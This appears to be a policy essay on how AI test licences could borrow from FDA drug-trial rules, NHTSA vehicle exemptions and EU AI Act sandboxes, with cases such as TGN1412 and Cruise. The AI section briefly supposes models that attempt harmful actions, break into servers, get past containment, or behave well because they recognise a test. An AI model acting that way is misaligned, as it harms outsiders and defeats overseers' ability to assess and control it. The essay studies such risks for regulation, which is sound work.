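In the 2013 fiscal year, the FDA's main drug centre received 1,410 initial INDs and put 125 of them, or 8.9%, on hold within the first 30 days. More than half of those on hold became active within a year. The most common reasons for a hold were problems with the drug's chemistry and manufacture, followed by problems with the clinical plan and then with the animal evidence. Hold rates were similar for companies and academic researchers, and for drugs for rare and common diseases. Sponsors could have avoided many of the holds by following existing guidance.

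Sponsors know what the FDA expects, often discuss their plans with it beforehand, and may fix weak applications before filing them, so the low rate of holds does not mean that the review is a formality. But the rate does not measure how many injuries the holds prevented or how many dangerous trials passed. The figure is also old. Pink Sheet's later *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* puts holds for drugs at a 12-year high in the rest of its headline. The public often learns of a hold only because the sponsor discloses it.

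Critics say the system sends early research abroad. Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026) reports that Martin Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, put the average time from requesting a pre-application meeting to getting permission to start a trial at about 380 days in the United States, compared with 220 in China. If those figures are right, the 30-day review takes up less than a tenth of the American total, and most of the time is spent preparing the application and getting advice.

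The FDA opened a pilot programme in September to shorten that earlier stage, and took applications until 30 October (FDA, 2026). Each sponsor works with an outside research institution, and the FDA reviews parts of the application as they become ready. These institutions may include hospitals, contract research companies and regulatory advisers, according to the pilot's guidance (FDA, 2026). *FDA's Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus* (Wicks, 2026) explains that the formal 30-day review stays the same and the FDA keeps all its powers. In August, Wicks asked how the agency would handle the institutions' conflicts of interest and whether the extra meetings would save staff time or only move the work. In November, the acting commissioner spoke of significant interest in the pilot, according to RAPS's *Acting FDA commissioner touts strong interest in early-stage trial pilot*.

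A larger change would need Congress to act. Eglovitch (2026) reported in *FDA budget proposal* that the agency had asked for a notification pathway for Phase 1 trials. Several members of Congress have pointed to Australia, where an ethics committee reviews many early trials and the sponsor notifies the national regulator. As of July 2026, Cooley described the congressional proposals as drafts and committee directions without the force of law. Notification would save time, but it would depend almost entirely on the quality of the ethics committees, and both an ethics committee and a regulator approved the worst early trial of this century.

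### Containing harm: the TGN1412 trial

On 13 March 2006, in the first human trial of an antibody called TGN1412, six healthy men received the drug at Northwick Park Hospital in London. Two more volunteers received a placebo. The German company TeGenero had designed the antibody to activate certain immune cells. The staff dosed the men about ten minutes apart, and all six had received the drug by the time they began to fall ill, within roughly an hour to an hour and a half. They had a violent immune reaction, and several of their organs failed. All six survived, but one lost toes and parts of his fingers.

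The trial was in Britain, and the British medicines regulator, not the FDA, had authorised it. The regulator's investigators later found no contamination or dosing error that explained the reaction. The men received one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated, but the monkeys were a poor guide because some of their immune cells lacked the target that the drug acts on in humans. Later calculations suggested that the men's dose had occupied around nine-tenths of the available targets in their bodies.

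At the end of 2006, an expert group led by the immunologist Gordon Duff recommended giving a risky new drug to one person first and waiting long enough to see the reaction before dosing the next. It also recommended basing the first dose on the smallest amount likely to have any effect in humans, as well as on what animals could tolerate. European guidance adopted both ideas in 2007. A gap of a few hours between doses would probably have limited the injuries from TGN1412 to one man instead of six, though it would not have made the drug safe.

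Staggered dosing also depends on staff stopping when a subject shows signs of harm. In January 2016, in Rennes, France, a volunteer in a trial of the drug BIA 10-2474 went to hospital on the evening of his fifth daily dose. The next morning, staff gave another dose to the other five men in his group. The first man died, and several of the others suffered neurological injuries. European regulators revised their guidance again in 2017, with more emphasis on rules for stopping a trial. In the United States, Part 312 does not require an interval between subjects, so staggering depends on the trial's protocol and on a reviewer noticing if the protocol omits it.

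### Reports that never came, and reports that said little

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 when he joined a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. He had a mild form of a liver disorder that he controlled with diet and medicine. In September 1999, researchers infused him with a modified virus carrying a working gene, and he died four days later.

The FDA found that liver reactions in earlier volunteers should have led the team to stop under its own protocol, and that the team had not reported them properly. The consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after receiving a related treatment. The lead scientist also had a stake in a company that could profit from the work. In 2005 the university and another institution involved in the trial each paid the government just over $500,000 to settle civil claims, without admitting wrongdoing.

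After the death, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of this research and had its own reporting rule, asked other teams using the same type of virus for their records. The teams disclosed 691 serious adverse events, only 39 of which they had reported promptly to the NIH. The rule covered events that the treatment probably did not cause, so the other 652 were not necessarily injuries from gene therapy, and the teams may have reported some of them to the FDA. Even so, researchers had largely ignored a clear duty to report to the NIH, and nobody had noticed before the death.

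The FDA later had the opposite problem of too many reports. In 2010 it tightened the rule on urgent drug reports so that sponsors would send only cases with some evidence that the drug was the cause. *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative* (Jarow, Casak, Chuk and colleagues, 2016) checked whether that had worked. In a random sample of 160 urgent reports from 2015, 86% were uninformative or did not meet the FDA's criteria, according to RAPS, a society for people who work in regulation. Jonathan Jarow, an FDA official, complained that sponsors "pull the fire alarm" too often, according to Pink Sheet's *Industry Needs To Submit Fewer Safety Reports, US FDA Official Says*. The sample came from the FDA's cancer office, where patients are often very ill already, so other fields may do better.

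Sponsors have a reason to over-report, since an unnecessary report takes them little effort and a missing one can end the trial. Much of the time and expense falls on others. Before the 2010 change, a small group of trial sites spent a median of 15 minutes and $22 processing each report, and few said that a report had changed how they ran a study. Investigators cannot ignore the reports because, as RAPS notes, the FDA considers reading them essential to protecting trial subjects. But they may miss an important report because it looks like all the others.

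In December 2025 the FDA (2025) replaced its older guidance on safety reporting with new documents for sponsors and investigators. The one for sponsors stresses looking at events together, according to RQA's *Sponsor responsibilities* (2025). One heart attack in a trial of elderly patients is weak evidence that the drug is harmful, but a higher rate of heart attacks among patients on the drug than among those on a placebo may be strong evidence. The final version also changed the recommended methods so that fewer people need to learn which patients got the drug. According to FDA instructions, commercial sponsors have had to file individual case reports as structured electronic data since April 2026. This should make patterns easier to find.

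FDA's *Investigational New Drug Application Annual Reporting* (2022) proposed replacing the yearly report with a fuller safety update, but the old requirement was still in the regulations in June 2026.

### Thalidomide and the investigational loophole

In September 1960, the drug company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. The sedative was already popular in Europe. At the time, an application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA acted. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, repeatedly found the application incomplete, and each time the 60 days started again. Late in 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application in March 1962. Kelsey became famous for keeping thalidomide off the American market.

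Even so, the drug had reached about 20,000 Americans. A 1938 law let companies send unapproved drugs to qualified experts for investigation without telling the FDA. Richardson-Merrell gave more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 doctors, and its salesmen told them they did not have to report results. Several hundred of the patients were pregnant. When the FDA tried to trace the tablets in 1962, it found that many doctors had kept no record of who had taken them. At least 17 children in the United States were born with injuries from thalidomide, some to mothers who had obtained the drug abroad.

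The company called this distribution a clinical investigation, but it had most of the features of a sales campaign. It was far larger than any research question required, and it made doctors familiar with a product the company expected to launch soon. Congress tightened the law in October 1962, and the FDA's new rules required sponsors to notify it before testing a drug on people. The eCFR definitions still list "Notice of Claimed Investigational Exemption for a New Drug" as another name for an IND. To prevent the same abuse, the rules also ban test-marketing and needlessly long trials, and sponsors must file a protocol in which they explain how many people will take the drug and why. A company could hardly hand out a drug on that scale today without breaking several rules. It is much harder to detect when a company stretches an exemption slightly, such as by running a trial a little longer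 than the science requires.

### From drug trials to AI tests

Much of the IND could move into an AI test licence with few changes. It would be sensible to approve each protocol separately, because that ties approval to a particular test. In the invented case, the protocol would state how many tasks the two models will attempt, which tools and networks they can reach, what the developer will monitor and who can stop the run. Giving the models a new tool or running many more copies would resemble raising the dose, and would need an amendment. An authority could also copy the rule that a stopped test restarts only with express permission.

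Drug law works partly because a drug has a fixed composition. Reviewers can check that people receive the same substance that was tested in animals, and problems with chemistry and manufacturing were the most common reasons for clinical holds in 2013. An AI developer can retrain a model overnight, rewrite its standing instructions or connect it to new software, and the model may then behave differently under the same name. A licence could identify the exact version by a digital fingerprint of its files and a list of its tools and instructions. But a developer fixing a fault may produce dozens of versions in a week, so it would be more practical to license a defined family of versions, on condition that each new one first passes a short test in stricter isolation.

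AI tests also put different people at risk. A drug trial mainly endangers subjects who have agreed to take the drug, and the grounds for a Phase 1 hold protect those subjects. For everyone else, an IND contains little more than an environmental assessment or a claim that the trial does not need one. An AI model could break into a company's servers during a test without anyone having asked the company for consent. The closest case in drug law is emergency research on patients who cannot consent, where the FDA's silence does not count as permission. This is a good argument for requiring an express decision on any AI test that could seriously harm outsiders, and for reserving tacit approval for tests that need only notice.

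The equivalent of staggered dosing for AI is to run one copy of a model on a few tasks before running a thousand copies in parallel. This would catch a fault as common as TGN1412's, which injured everyone who took the drug. It is much less likely to catch the fault in the invented case, which produces a harmful action in 1 in 500 tasks. A first batch of 100 tasks has only an 18% chance of producing one, and the developer would need about 1,500 tasks for a 95% chance. The containment therefore has to be good enough for the full run from the start. Unlike a drug, a model might also behave well because it has recognised the test.

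Drug reporting rules would need to be applied carefully to a test designed to provoke bad behaviour. The old model's harmful attempts are expected, so under the FDA's definition the developer would not have to report each one urgently, and an authority would learn little from repeated reports of a known fault. But the authority would want to hear at once if the rate of these attempts rose well above 1 in 500, if the repaired model did something the protocol had not predicted, or if even one attempt got past the containment.

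## How vehicles that break safety standards are allowed on the road for testing

A prototype car on a public road endangers pedestrians and other drivers who never agreed to take part in the test. Testing an AI model that might harm outsiders is therefore more like road testing than like a drug trial.

American carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and they do not need a regulator's approval to sell them. Section 30112 of the U.S. Code forbids anyone to sell a vehicle that does not comply. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the standards, tests some vehicles after they go on sale, and can order a recall.

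A manufacturer and NHTSA may disagree about whether a vehicle complies with safety standards. In 2022, Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, certified that its vehicle met every standard, although the vehicle had no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the certification in 2023. It closed the inquiry in August 2025, when it gave Zoox an exemption and told the company to remove or cover any statement that the vehicles complied.

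The standards mostly concern equipment, such as brakes, lights and mirrors. None sets a minimum performance for an automated driving system, the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human. A developer can therefore install experimental driving software in an ordinary car and test it on public roads without a federal exemption, as Uber and Cruise did. The developer needs an exemption if it removes equipment that the standards require, such as the brake pedal.

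### Three federal exemptions

Developers of vehicles that do not comply have three main routes onto the road.

| Exemption | Who can use it | What they must show | Limits | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing exemption, 49 U.S.C. 30112(b)(10) | Manufacturers that had already distributed certified vehicles in the US before December 2015 | Nothing, as there is no application | Testing or evaluation only, with no sale afterwards | None in the statute |
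| Special exemption for research and demonstrations, 49 U.S.C. 30114(a) and Part 591 | Any company with a permitted purpose | The purpose and a description of the planned operation | Conditions that NHTSA writes for each project | Set for each project; one year for Zoox |
| Temporary exemption, Part 555 | Any manufacturer, though only small ones can plead hardship | One of four legal grounds, and consistency with the public interest and the safety law | 2,500 vehicles a year on every ground except hardship, plus any terms NHTSA sets | Two years, or three for hardship; renewable |

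Congress created the testing exemption in a transport law of December 2015. To qualify, a manufacturer must have sold certified vehicles and must have filed identification details with the government before that date. General Motors and Ford could qualify, but Zoox could not because it had not yet sold a vehicle. Manufacturers using the exemption do not have to tell NHTSA how many prototypes they are testing or where.

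A history of certified sales is some evidence that a company can follow safety rules, but little evidence that its latest prototype is safe to test. An AI law built the same way would let established developers test freely and make new ones apply, which would be hard to defend on safety grounds. The ban on later sales is a better idea to copy, although NHTSA has acknowledged a tension between it and the Part 555 exemptions, which let manufacturers sell non-complying vehicles. NHTSA believes the two can be reconciled.

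Special exemptions cover research, investigations, demonstrations, training, racing, show, and display. For decades NHTSA granted them only for imported vehicles, because its regulations in Part 591 covered only imports. Between 2016 and 2025 it exempted more than 460 imported automated vehicles for over 360 projects, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). In April 2025 the agency began accepting applications for American-built vehicles too, relying directly on the statute while it drafts permanent rules. It usually discusses questions with the applicant and then decides by letter, without the public comment period that Part 555 requires.

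NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* lists four grounds for a temporary exemption from safety standards. A manufacturer that makes fewer than 10,000 vehicles a year can argue that compliance would cause it substantial economic hardship, if it has tried in good faith to comply. Any manufacturer can seek an exemption to develop or evaluate a new safety feature or a low-emission vehicle, or argue that its vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies. NHTSA can end an exemption that no longer serves the public interest or that a company obtained with misleading information, and anyone may petition it to do so.

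The time limit in Part 555 applies to manufacturing, so a vehicle built under the exemption may still be carrying passengers years after the exemption expires. The vehicle remains subject to the exemption's terms for life. Because the manufacturer may also sell the vehicle, the exemption is closer to a temporary waiver than to a test licence.

Nuro, a maker of delivery robots, received the first Part 555 exemption for an automated vehicle in February 2020. Its R2 carried no people and could not exceed 25 miles per hour. NHTSA excused it from rules on mirrors, windshields and backup-camera displays, and allowed up to 5,000 vehicles over two years. In return, Nuro had to report on how the vehicles performed and consult the communities where it used them. No other company received a Part 555 exemption for an automated vehicle for more than five years, as CBT News noted when NHTSA promised faster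 reviews in 2025. General Motors applied in 2022 for the Cruise Origin, a van without a steering wheel, and shelved the vehicle in 2024 without receiving a decision.

### The conditions on Zoox's 2025 demonstration

On 4 August 2025, NHTSA (2025) gave Zoox a special exemption to carry members of the public, 60 days after the company asked for one. It was the first such exemption for an American-built automated vehicle. The exemption letter set 28 conditions and is probably the best existing model for the text of an AI test licence.

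The permission covered only the vehicles listed in an appendix, and Zoox had to apply again to add more, even of the same model. The vehicles could use specified routes and areas in Foster City and San Francisco, California, and in Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas. They could not run in heavy rain, thick fog or winds above 25 miles per hour. Zoox could not charge fares that brought in revenue or carry children under eight, and it had to tell passengers about the exemption before they boarded. Pedestrians, who could not opt out, would learn of the demonstration through press releases and community outreach.

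At first Zoox could run no more than 50 vehicles at a time. To run more, it had to report on a full month of operation, supply performance data, meet with NHTSA and reasonably consider the agency's feedback. This let officials review results before more people were exposed, which Part 312 does not guarantee in a drug trial. But NHTSA did not require Zoox to achieve a particular result, at least in the public version of the letter, which has redactions.

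Zoox's vehicles had to use a named version of the driving software, or a later one with "at least the same level" of functionality. Zoox also needed NHTSA's permission for any change to the vehicles' capabilities, and had to give the agency at least 45 days to answer. Read together, these conditions let Zoox install routine updates but left the company to judge which updates were routine. A licence for an AI model would need an upper limit on capability as well as a minimum, because a more capable version may be more dangerous.

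A trained remote assistant had to be on duty, attentive and ready to stop each vehicle. Zoox had one business day to report a crash or an injury. It had five business days to report less serious events, including traffic citations, unexpected lane departures, and vehicles that blocked a lane for more than two minutes and needed outside help. Each month it also had to report hard braking, unplanned help from remote staff, connections lost for more than 15 seconds, and the miles each vehicle had driven.

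Reports of minor events matter because a small fleet is unlikely to drive enough miles to reveal the worst ones. Roughly 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. If 105 robotaxis each drove 50,000 miles in a year, they would cover about 5 million miles. Even if they were ten times as deadly as ordinary traffic, they would have a slightly better than even chance of killing nobody. A year without a death would therefore be weak evidence of safety, while frequent hard braking or lane departures could expose a fault much sooner.

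NHTSA could change, suspend or revoke the permission at its discretion. The permission expired after a year, and Zoox then had 15 days to prove that it had exported or destroyed the vehicles or would keep them off public roads.

### California's permits

States decide who may drive on their roads, so a developer with a federal exemption may still need a state permit. In 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles issued separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. Developers needed $5 million in insurance or an equivalent guarantee, and could not charge passengers during tests. To test without a driver, they also had to have a communication link to the vehicle and a plan for dealing with police and firefighters, and certify that the vehicle met federal standards or had an exemption.

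The California Public Utilities Commission separately controlled passenger services and fares. Either agency could stop a company from running a paid driverless service, which gave the public some protection if one of them was too lenient. The two-permit system still applied in July 2026, when InsideEVs reported that Zoox needed approval from both agencies to charge fares in California.

Companies with test permits had to report collisions within ten days and file an annual count of "disengagements", occasions when a human took over or the system gave up control for safety reasons. The counts were a poor measure of safety. A company could improve its figure by testing on easy roads. A company that told its drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble also looked worse than one that told them to wait. News reports ranked companies by these figures, so cautious testing could harm a company's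 reputation. An AI authority that published how often each developer stopped a test would give developers a similar incentive to avoid stopping tests.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

Uber began testing automated cars in San Francisco in December 2016 and refused to apply for California's permit. The state's DMV revoked the registration of its 16 cars, and Uber moved them to Arizona, which did not require a testing permit and whose governor welcomed them. The cars were Volvos that met the federal standards, so Uber did not need a federal exemption either.

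On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates crashes but cannot make rules, found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the label changed it discarded the record of her previous movements, so it could not predict her path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but then waited one second, a delay Uber had built in to keep false alarms from causing hard braking.

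The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever the experimental software was driving. The safety operator was then the only backup, and she was watching a television programme on her phone. Uber had earlier reduced the crew from two people to one. The investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

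The investigators recommended that Arizona require an application with a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators, and have independent experts evaluate it before granting a permit. They also asked NHTSA to make developers submit safety self-assessments, which remained voluntary. A competent reviewer would probably have objected to a test that switched off the car's emergency brakes and relied on a bored operator working alone at night. The equivalent question for an AI test is which barriers would still work if the person watching the screen stopped paying attention.

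Uber's move to Arizona also suggests that AI developers could avoid a licence by testing elsewhere. A developer could move a test to servers in another state or country more easily than Uber moved its cars. A test licence would therefore need to apply to the developer wherever it ran the model, or at least wherever the government could enforce it.

### Cruise's incomplete account

Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors, had permission to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco when one of its cars seriously injured a pedestrian on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit her first and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

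Cruise met regulators the next day. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, staff meant to play the full video without explaining it but had trouble with the internet connection, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. More than 100 employees already knew about it. The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA.

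On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that its vehicles posed an unreasonable risk to the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped its driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 vehicles. In 2024 it agreed to pay $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine, and it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

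The fines came to about $2.1 million, which was trivial for a company that lost well over a billion dollars a year. Losing the permits did far more damage, because Cruise could not operate without them. This is a reason to make honest reporting a condition of a test licence, so that an authority can halt the test if a developer misleads it. The case also shows why a regulator should obtain original records as well as the company's description. Zoox's 2025 conditions, for example, required video of the entire event after any crash or injury.

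### The federal crash-reporting order

NHTSA could penalise Cruise because of a standing order it issued in June 2021. The order requires named companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, or driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a human supervises. It covers ordinary cars with added software as well as exempted vehicles. Before the order, NHTSA learned of such crashes from the news, the police or companies that chose to tell it.

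Companies originally had one day to report the most serious crashes. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 gives them five days and lets them report less severe crashes monthly, according to Smart Cities Dive. Companies no longer have to file a report for a month without crashes, and two companies need not report the same crash. NHTSA also stopped requiring reports of some kinds of crash that had seldom led it to investigate. These changes were a reasonable response to receiving too many uninformative reports, a problem drug regulators also have, but five days is a long time to leave a dangerous fault on the road. Zoox had to report within one business day under its exemption.

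From June to the end of 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving driver assistance. Its follow-up with companies contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls by July 2026. The order has therefore helped the agency find defects, but the totals cannot show which vehicles are safest. NHTSA does not collect the miles driven under the order, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. A robotaxi operator with cameras on every car will learn of minor crashes that a carmaker may never hear about from its customers. And because the amendment changed which crashes count, a fall in reports after June 2025 would not prove that roads were safer.

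A draft of the SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill on automated vehicles, would partly fix this by requiring manufacturers to report every quarter how far these vehicles had driven (Bilirakis, 2026, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390*). An authority that collected incident reports from AI tests would similarly need to know how many tasks each model had attempted.

### From free rides to paid service

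Some holders of test exemptions have tried to use their vehicles for ordinary services. In 2018 the transport company Transdev used an imported driverless shuttle to take children to school in Babcock Ranch, Florida. NHTSA ordered Transdev to stop because it had allowed the shuttle in for a demonstration, not for use as a school bus. The breach was easy to find because Transdev had publicised the service. An AI developer that quietly used a test model for office work would be harder to catch.

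Zoox applied for a Part 555 exemption on 22 August 2025, 18 days after receiving permission for the free demonstration. *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register in March and drew 120 comments. NHTSA (2026) then exempted the robotaxi from parts of eight standards, including those on windshield wipers, rear visibility and brakes. The exemption lasts from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028, and began four days before the demonstration permission was due to expire.

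Zoox can build up to 2,500 vehicles a year under the exemption and convert its 105 demonstration vehicles to paid service, according to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026). Part 555 had previously covered only vehicles built after an exemption took effect. NHTSA changed that with an interim rule in the same package of measures, announced in *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. The rule let Zoox charge for rides in vehicles it would otherwise have had to export, destroy or keep off public roads. The company planned to start charging in Las Vegas in August.

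NHTSA made a new decision after public comment, so this was not a case of a company stretching its permission. But if a test fleet can later earn money, its owner has a reason to build more vehicles than the test needs.

NHTSA can change where and how Zoox operates through "operational authorizations", which it plans to update as the technology develops. This suits software that changes every few weeks better than terms fixed for the life of the vehicle would. It also lets the agency expand a service after the public has commented on a narrower one. NHTSA will publish each authorisation, but its guidance does not provide for another comment period.

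The 2026 exemption does not certify that Zoox's software drives safely. In its decision, quoted by Axios, NHTSA noted that no performance requirements exist for a system that replaces the driver, and that in an exemption decision it had "no authority to require a higher level of safety performance". The agency could ask whether the robotaxi stopped as quickly as a car with a brake pedal, but it had no standard to apply to the software. Cathy Chase of Advocates for Highway Safety told Axios there was no evidence yet that automated vehicles are safe. An AI law would have the same gap if it required developers to install particular safeguards but set no standard for how the model behaves. The authority could judge whether a substitute safeguard was adequate, but it would have no legal basis for asking whether the model was dangerous.

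NHTSA started work in March 2026 on performance requirements for driving systems, and a three-year, $5 million research project is meant to speed up that work. The SELF DRIVE draft would instead require each manufacturer to prepare a safety case for its driving system and give it to the government on request. A House subcommittee advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026, Smart Cities Dive reported. The bill would also authorise limited testing "for commercial purposes", according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce memo *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Legislative Markup on February 10, 2026* (2026). That would weaken the separation between testing and business that the 2015 exemption was meant to create.

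Only Congress can raise the limit of 2,500 vehicles a year, because the statute sets it. In 2017 the House passed a bill that would have raised it in stages to 100,000 per manufacturer, but the Senate never passed a matching bill. The current reform bill is the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which the committee memo describes as making "significant reforms" to these exemptions. The full committee approved it 48–1 in May 2026, according to Fleet Maintenance's *House committee advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which includes R2R provisions*. In June the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) described it as part of the committee's contribution to a larger transport bill.

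The limit may matter less if NHTSA finishes rewriting the standards for vehicles without human controls. The agency has proposed changes to the rules on wipers, brakes and other equipment, and expects that these may make individual exemptions unnecessary. A company could then certify any number of robotaxis without pedals, just as it certifies other cars. NHTSA would also lose its chance to set operating conditions like those it imposed on Zoox, unless it or Congress first adopted new rules for the driving software.

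## Regulatory sandboxes and the EU's real-world testing permits

Drug companies and carmakers test unapproved products under rules written for their own industry. A regulatory sandbox is a more general arrangement in which a regulator supervises a time-limited trial of a new product on terms agreed with the company. The idea emerged about ten years ago, according to Genicot's *From Blueprint to Reality*, and has since spread from finance to energy, health care, transport and AI.

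These schemes offer quite different things under the same name. Some relax the rules, as the central bank of the Philippines did in 2004 when it let two telecommunications companies offer mobile money without the usual restrictions. It watched them closely and issued formal guidelines five years later. Others provide a place to test, such as the "supercharged sandbox" that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has run since 2025, where firms can try out AI on Nvidia's computing equipment and software.

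Many sandboxes offer only advice. Data-protection authorities in France, Norway and Denmark help companies comply with the law, but EU law does not let them waive it. For this reason, the French authority avoids the term "regulatory sandbox" and calls its scheme a "sandbox". An authority that has only given advice may never have had to refuse a test or order one to stop, so a country with a busy sandbox may not have an office that could license tests.

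### The Financial Conduct Authority's sandbox

The FCA opened its sandbox in 2016, and regulators in dozens of countries copied it. British law requires firms to get the FCA's authorisation before offering most financial services, which takes a lot of time and money for a product that may not work. In the sandbox, a firm could get a restricted authorisation that covered only its test. The FCA could also waive or modify its own rules (but not Acts of Parliament), explain how a rule applied to the product, or promise not to take enforcement action if the firm kept to the agreed terms.

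To enter the sandbox, a firm had to show that its product was new, that customers stood to benefit, and that the product couldn't be tested without the sandbox. The firm and the FCA then agreed on the number of customers, the length of the test and how to end it. The safeguards depended on the product. When firms tested automated investment advice, for example, qualified advisers reviewed the software's recommendations.

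The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox Lessons Learned Report* (2017) covered the first two rounds, in which the FCA received 146 applications and accepted 50, of which 41 went on to a test. About 90% of the firms that finished testing in the first round were continuing towards a wider launch. That is encouraging, but the FCA had picked firms it thought were promising, and the report did not compare them with similar firms outside the sandbox.

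### Evidence on funding and on consumers

The FCA admitted firms to its sandbox in successive rounds, so Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and Merrouche, in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2020), could compare firms that had already entered with firms that entered later. They also compared entrants with similar firms that never entered. Entering the sandbox raised the amount of capital a firm obtained by about 15% and its probability of raising any capital by about 50%. It also improved firms' survival rates and increased their patenting.

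The comparison with later entrants is more persuasive, because the FCA eventually chose those firms too. The firms admitted first may still have been readier to raise money, but the two comparisons gave similar results, and the effect on funding is probably real.

This is not evidence that the sandbox protected consumers. No study of comparable quality appears to have measured whether customers in the tests lost money or bought unsuitable products more often than other customers. The FCA's 2017 report describes the safeguards but does not make that comparison. Even a low number of complaints would be hard to interpret, because the tests were small and the FCA had turned away about two-thirds of applicants beforehand.

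A sandbox for legal services in Utah has produced better information about harm. Since 2020 the state's supreme court has let some companies owned by non-lawyers provide legal help. It requires them to report both how many services they provide and what complaints they receive, so it can calculate a complaint rate. The published figures have shown roughly one complaint of harm for every several thousand services. Complaints probably understate the harm, because a client may not realise for years that legal advice was bad.

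The funding study also reported signs that entering the sandbox reassured investors who knew little about a firm. Investors might similarly treat a licence to test an unsafe AI model as an endorsement, although it would mean only that the authority considered the test well contained. The American ban on promoting an experimental drug as safe or effective would be worth copying for this reason.

### What an EU sandbox offers

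The EU AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, alone or shared with other states. Under Article 57 (current text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*), a company and the national authority agree on a sandbox plan that sets out the project's objectives, conditions, timetable and methods. The company can then develop, train and test its system under supervision, sometimes with real users, before it goes on the market.

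Article 58 gives the authority three months to decide on an application. Participation is free for small and medium-sized companies, apart from exceptional costs (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 58*). The article sets no maximum length for a project, but the period must suit the project's scale and complexity, and the authority may extend it.

During the project, the authority advises the company and watches for risks. If it finds a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the company must adequately reduce that risk. For example, if the authority noticed that recruitment software being tested consistently ranked women below equally qualified men, it could suspend the test while the company tried to fix the fault, and end the test permanently if no fix worked. The authority would have to inform the AI Office of the suspension.

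This power is narrower than the FDA's clinical hold. Article 57 seems to allow suspension only when effective mitigation is impossible, while the FDA can stop a drug trial because it has too little information to judge the risk. Article 57 also requires authorities to use their discretion "with the objective of supporting innovation in AI in the Union". An official who wanted to stop a promising but poorly understood test would have to argue against that objective.

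When a company leaves the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did and learned. The company can also ask for written proof of the activities it successfully completed. Other officials must take both documents "positively into account" when they check whether the system complies with the Act, although neither document proves that it does. The exit report becomes public only if the company and the authority both agree. Authorities must also write annual reports that cover incidents and lessons, but they may publish only an abstract, so outsiders could learn very little about a test that went badly.

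### Why protection from fines may add little

A company that keeps to its sandbox plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined for breaching the AI Act. It must still pay for any damage it causes to others.

For now, the sandbox's protection from fines covers few breaches that a company could commit. Sandbox projects take place before release, when most of the Act's duties for AI systems do not yet apply, and the rules for high-risk systems are not yet in force. According to the timeline in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), those rules will apply from December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

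Protection from fines could matter more under other laws, such as data-protection law, which applies as soon as a company handles personal data, even in a laboratory. Article 57 also rules out fines under such laws if the responsible authority actively helped to supervise the project and gave guidance on compliance. It is doubtful that the AI Act can rule out these fines, because it also leaves the powers of data-protection authorities intact.

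Article 59 lets a company in a sandbox reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose, if it is developing AI in the public interest in areas such as health, energy or transport. The company must show that it needs the data to meet the rules for high-risk systems and that anonymous or synthetic data would not be enough. Apart from this, companies in an EU sandbox mostly gain advice from the regulator.

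### Article 60, condition by condition

Article 60 is much closer to a test licence. It lets a company test a high-risk AI system on real people without first completing the conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The article is meant for tests outside a sandbox, but authorities must also check real-world tests inside a sandbox against it, and may relax the time limit for those tests. The Act's outright bans, such as the one on manipulative AI that causes significant harm, still apply.

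The company must meet all the conditions below, which come from activeMind.legal's *Article 60*.

| Subject | Condition |
|---|---|
| Plan | The company submits a testing plan to the market surveillance authority of the country where the test will take place |
| Approval | The authority approves the test and the plan; if it does not answer within 30 days, this counts as approval unless national law excludes tacit approval |
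| Registration | The company registers the test under a unique number, usually in an EU database; entries for policing, migration and border control are not public |
| Presence in the EU | The company has an establishment or a legal representative there |
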